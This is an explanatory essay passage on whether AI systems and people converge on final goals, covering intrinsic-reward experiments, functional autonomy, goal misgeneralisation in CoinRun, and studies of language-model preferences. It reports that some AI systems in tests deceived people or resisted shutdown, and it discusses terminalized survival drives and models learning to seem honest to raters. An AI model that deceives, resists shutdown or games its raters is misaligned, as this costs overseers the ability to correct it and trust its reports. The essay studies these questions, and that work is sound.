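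An animal rewarded only for food could still learn to value water, much as Schultz and colleagues' monkeys learned to value a light that came before juice. But each animal would have to learn the connection between water and food for itself. Animals need water in every environment, so a dislike of thirst can be built in, while details that vary, such as where the water is, have to be learned.

In the second experiment, the food was in boxes that the animal had to open, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized hungry animals less when they opened a box (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). The animals therefore spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and were ready when the food came. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity.

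Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the limit itself. A simulated bird had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally good and the bird wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing something it hadn't done lately:

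novelty = 1 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9. The best mixture of rewards for worms and novelty greatly helped birds with intermediate planning ability, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. It gave no advantage to birds that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

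In a harder version, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square. When it was rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about 0.009 per 1,000 steps, fewer than the 6 it would have eaten by acting at random. With the best mixture of rewards, which gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as worms, it ate about 75. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 115.

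*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, later described the two kinds of reward as one that evaluates behaviour and one that guides it. When an agent has limited resources, the best guiding reward can differ from the evaluating one. Humans and AI systems both have limited resources, so this is a good reason to think shared constraints could affect final goals. This difference would also explain why evolution gave people curiosity and a sweet tooth instead of a wish for as many descendants as possible.

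But which goals are useful depends on the environment and the agent's limits. Disliking thirst helps only if thirst interferes with eating, and a reward for novelty helps only an agent that can't plan far enough ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from such rewards, so the case for them should weaken as AI systems get better at planning. These rewards also have to be found through a search. Evolution did this for animals, and the researchers did it here by trying thousands of candidate reward functions. If developers write a reward function and never change it, the system won't become curious merely because curiosity would help.

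### How a means becomes an end

Means can also become ends within a single life. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, which he called *functional autonomy*. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport also cited evidence from animals, including rats that had learned a habit while hungry and often performed it when full.

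The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. He argued that if practice turned means into ends, people should have the strongest urge to do what they practise most, such as walking and getting dressed. Allport replied that only unfinished skills have this effect. Someone learning to drive is eager to drive, whereas an experienced driver wants to get somewhere. He thought art, science and love remain motives for life because nobody perfects them. This answers McDougall's objection but makes the theory harder to test, since one can describe almost any lasting interest as unfinished. The evidence from rats is also weak, because an animal can repeat a habit without wanting anything.

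If Allport was right, though, and many kinds of agents need resources and survival as means, then those agents might come to value both for their own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such goals "terminalized". In some tests, AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, and Carlsmith mentions an intrinsic drive towards power or survival as one possible explanation. Other possible explanations are that the systems were trying to complete their tasks or were shifting between humanlike characters.

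This is probably the most direct route from shared pressures to shared final goals, but Allport drew nearly the opposite conclusion from functional autonomy. He used the theory to attack psychologists who traced every adult interest to a short list of instincts. He thought people's motives vary almost without limit, because different histories turn different means into ends. If people who start with the same infant needs end up wanting such different things, AI systems with quite different histories are unlikely to want what people want.

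### The coin and the end of the level

A trained agent can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue something other than what its training rewarded, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged competently but usually ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

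No amount of practice on the original levels could have prevented this. Let *R* be the reward for getting the coin and *R*′ a reward for reaching the end. If the two are equal in every training level, then for any way of playing π,

average *R* under π = average *R*′ under π.

An agent whose goal is the coin therefore gets the same score as one whose goal is to reach the end. Both goals are consistent with success in training, so which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for that network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the easier goals to involve simpler features or more frequent feedback.

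It isn't obvious which wrong goal the agent had. It might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured the simpler description "move right". The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future rewards had also learned different substitutes for the coin. The forum essay *Reward Function Design* attributes the problem to the learned estimate. An agent of this kind generally judges its plans by that estimate, which approximates the true reward in training but can differ from it in new situations.

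Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows a means becoming an end. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time. It resembled Allport's miser, who perhaps learned thrift in hard times and goes on hoarding without any need to. The agent had learned nothing from people, so copying can't explain the resemblance. But its attachment to keys came from a shortage that the researchers had arranged, and a different shortage would presumably have produced a different attachment.

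Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is the right one. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

More varied training can settle such questions. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated their result and found that an agent trained with coins placed randomly in the last fifth of each level would pursue coins anywhere in a level. This supports the idea that rewarding a wide enough range of choices would leave few possible motives. However, the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate, while developers of a general assistant would first have to think of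 the other goals it might learn.

Scores on new levels can also be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with moved coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent trained on the same levels, then kept learning in the new ones without any information about rewards there. It turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent didn't. The rewards were therefore compatible with either goal, and the difference between these two agents came from the learning procedure.

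### Do language models come to prefer the same things?

If final goals are so underdetermined, one would expect different AI systems to want different things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that language models' preferences instead become more alike as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a *utility* for each outcome, modelled as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

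*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better these utilities predicted its choices. More capable models were also less likely to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random between each pair would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

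Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but coherent answers alone don't show this. A model that had learned which outcomes people generally consider better would also give coherent answers, whether or not it would act on them. The questions about paintings are a step towards testing action, but they still measure only the model's answers. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is evidence that the models represent these utilities but not that they pursue them.

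GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, yet it might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden bias, but the model may instead have no stable preference and answer differently depending on the kind of question.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converge because the models learned from overlapping data. If so, the result is closer to copying than to independent convergence, much like the agreement between language and vision models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Larger models also discounted future money as people do. The value they placed on a sum *n* months away fell roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + *kn*), where *k* is a constant, instead of by the same percentage every month. Models could have learned this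 pattern from human writing, and the experiment doesn't test whether a shared constraint would produce it.

The models' preferences only partly match what instrumental convergence predicts. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's account suggests. But they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power did not change with capability. Copying human writing could explain all these results, since people mostly write about brainwashing and conquest as bad. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could pretrain similar models on texts from societies with very different values and see whether the models' preferences still grew more alike.

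### Representing a value and being moved by it

AI systems might come to share human moral concepts even if they don't share human motives. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes concepts that almost any capable learner would discover, because they summarise the world so well, from concepts that may arise only among learners with similar data and pressures. The temperature of a gas may be an example of the first kind. If goodness is too, AI systems might find much the same concept however developers train them. Otherwise, whether they find it may depend largely on how closely their data and pressures resemble those of people.

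One reader of the essay suggests that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, people in different cultures would share an idea of goodness, but intelligent social insects might not share it. Language models have never lived in such groups, but they have to predict people who do, and a human concept of goodness is useful for that.

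Another reader points out that concepts and instincts are separate. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they have concepts of both. Someone who understands cruelty may use that understanding to prevent it or to practise it. Showing that an AI system has the human concept of goodness would therefore not show what its motives are.

Carlsmith accepts this but thinks the concepts still make humanlike motives more likely. Natural selection couldn't make people care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model already represents honesty and helpfulness when post-training begins, so developers can try to make it care about them. They could still fail, because being honest and seeming honest to the people who rate the answers will usually earn the same reward, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level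 did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that this will be catastrophic once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds strange drives plausible but disputes that they must lead to disaster. If an AI system reshaped the whole future according to its own values, even a small error in those values might ruin it. A system that follows instructions, and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power, leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

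On this view, the motives that matter most for safety are those that rule out certain actions, like the refusal to deceive in the example of the two drug-finding plans. These motives could be quite unlike human conscience as long as they work in every dangerous situation the system actually meets. Carlsmith admits that it is harder to predict how unfamiliar motives will apply in new situations, and that a system with long-term aims of its own might find a harmful plan its refusals don't cover. Carlsmith also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than people, and wants any period when we have to do so to be short.
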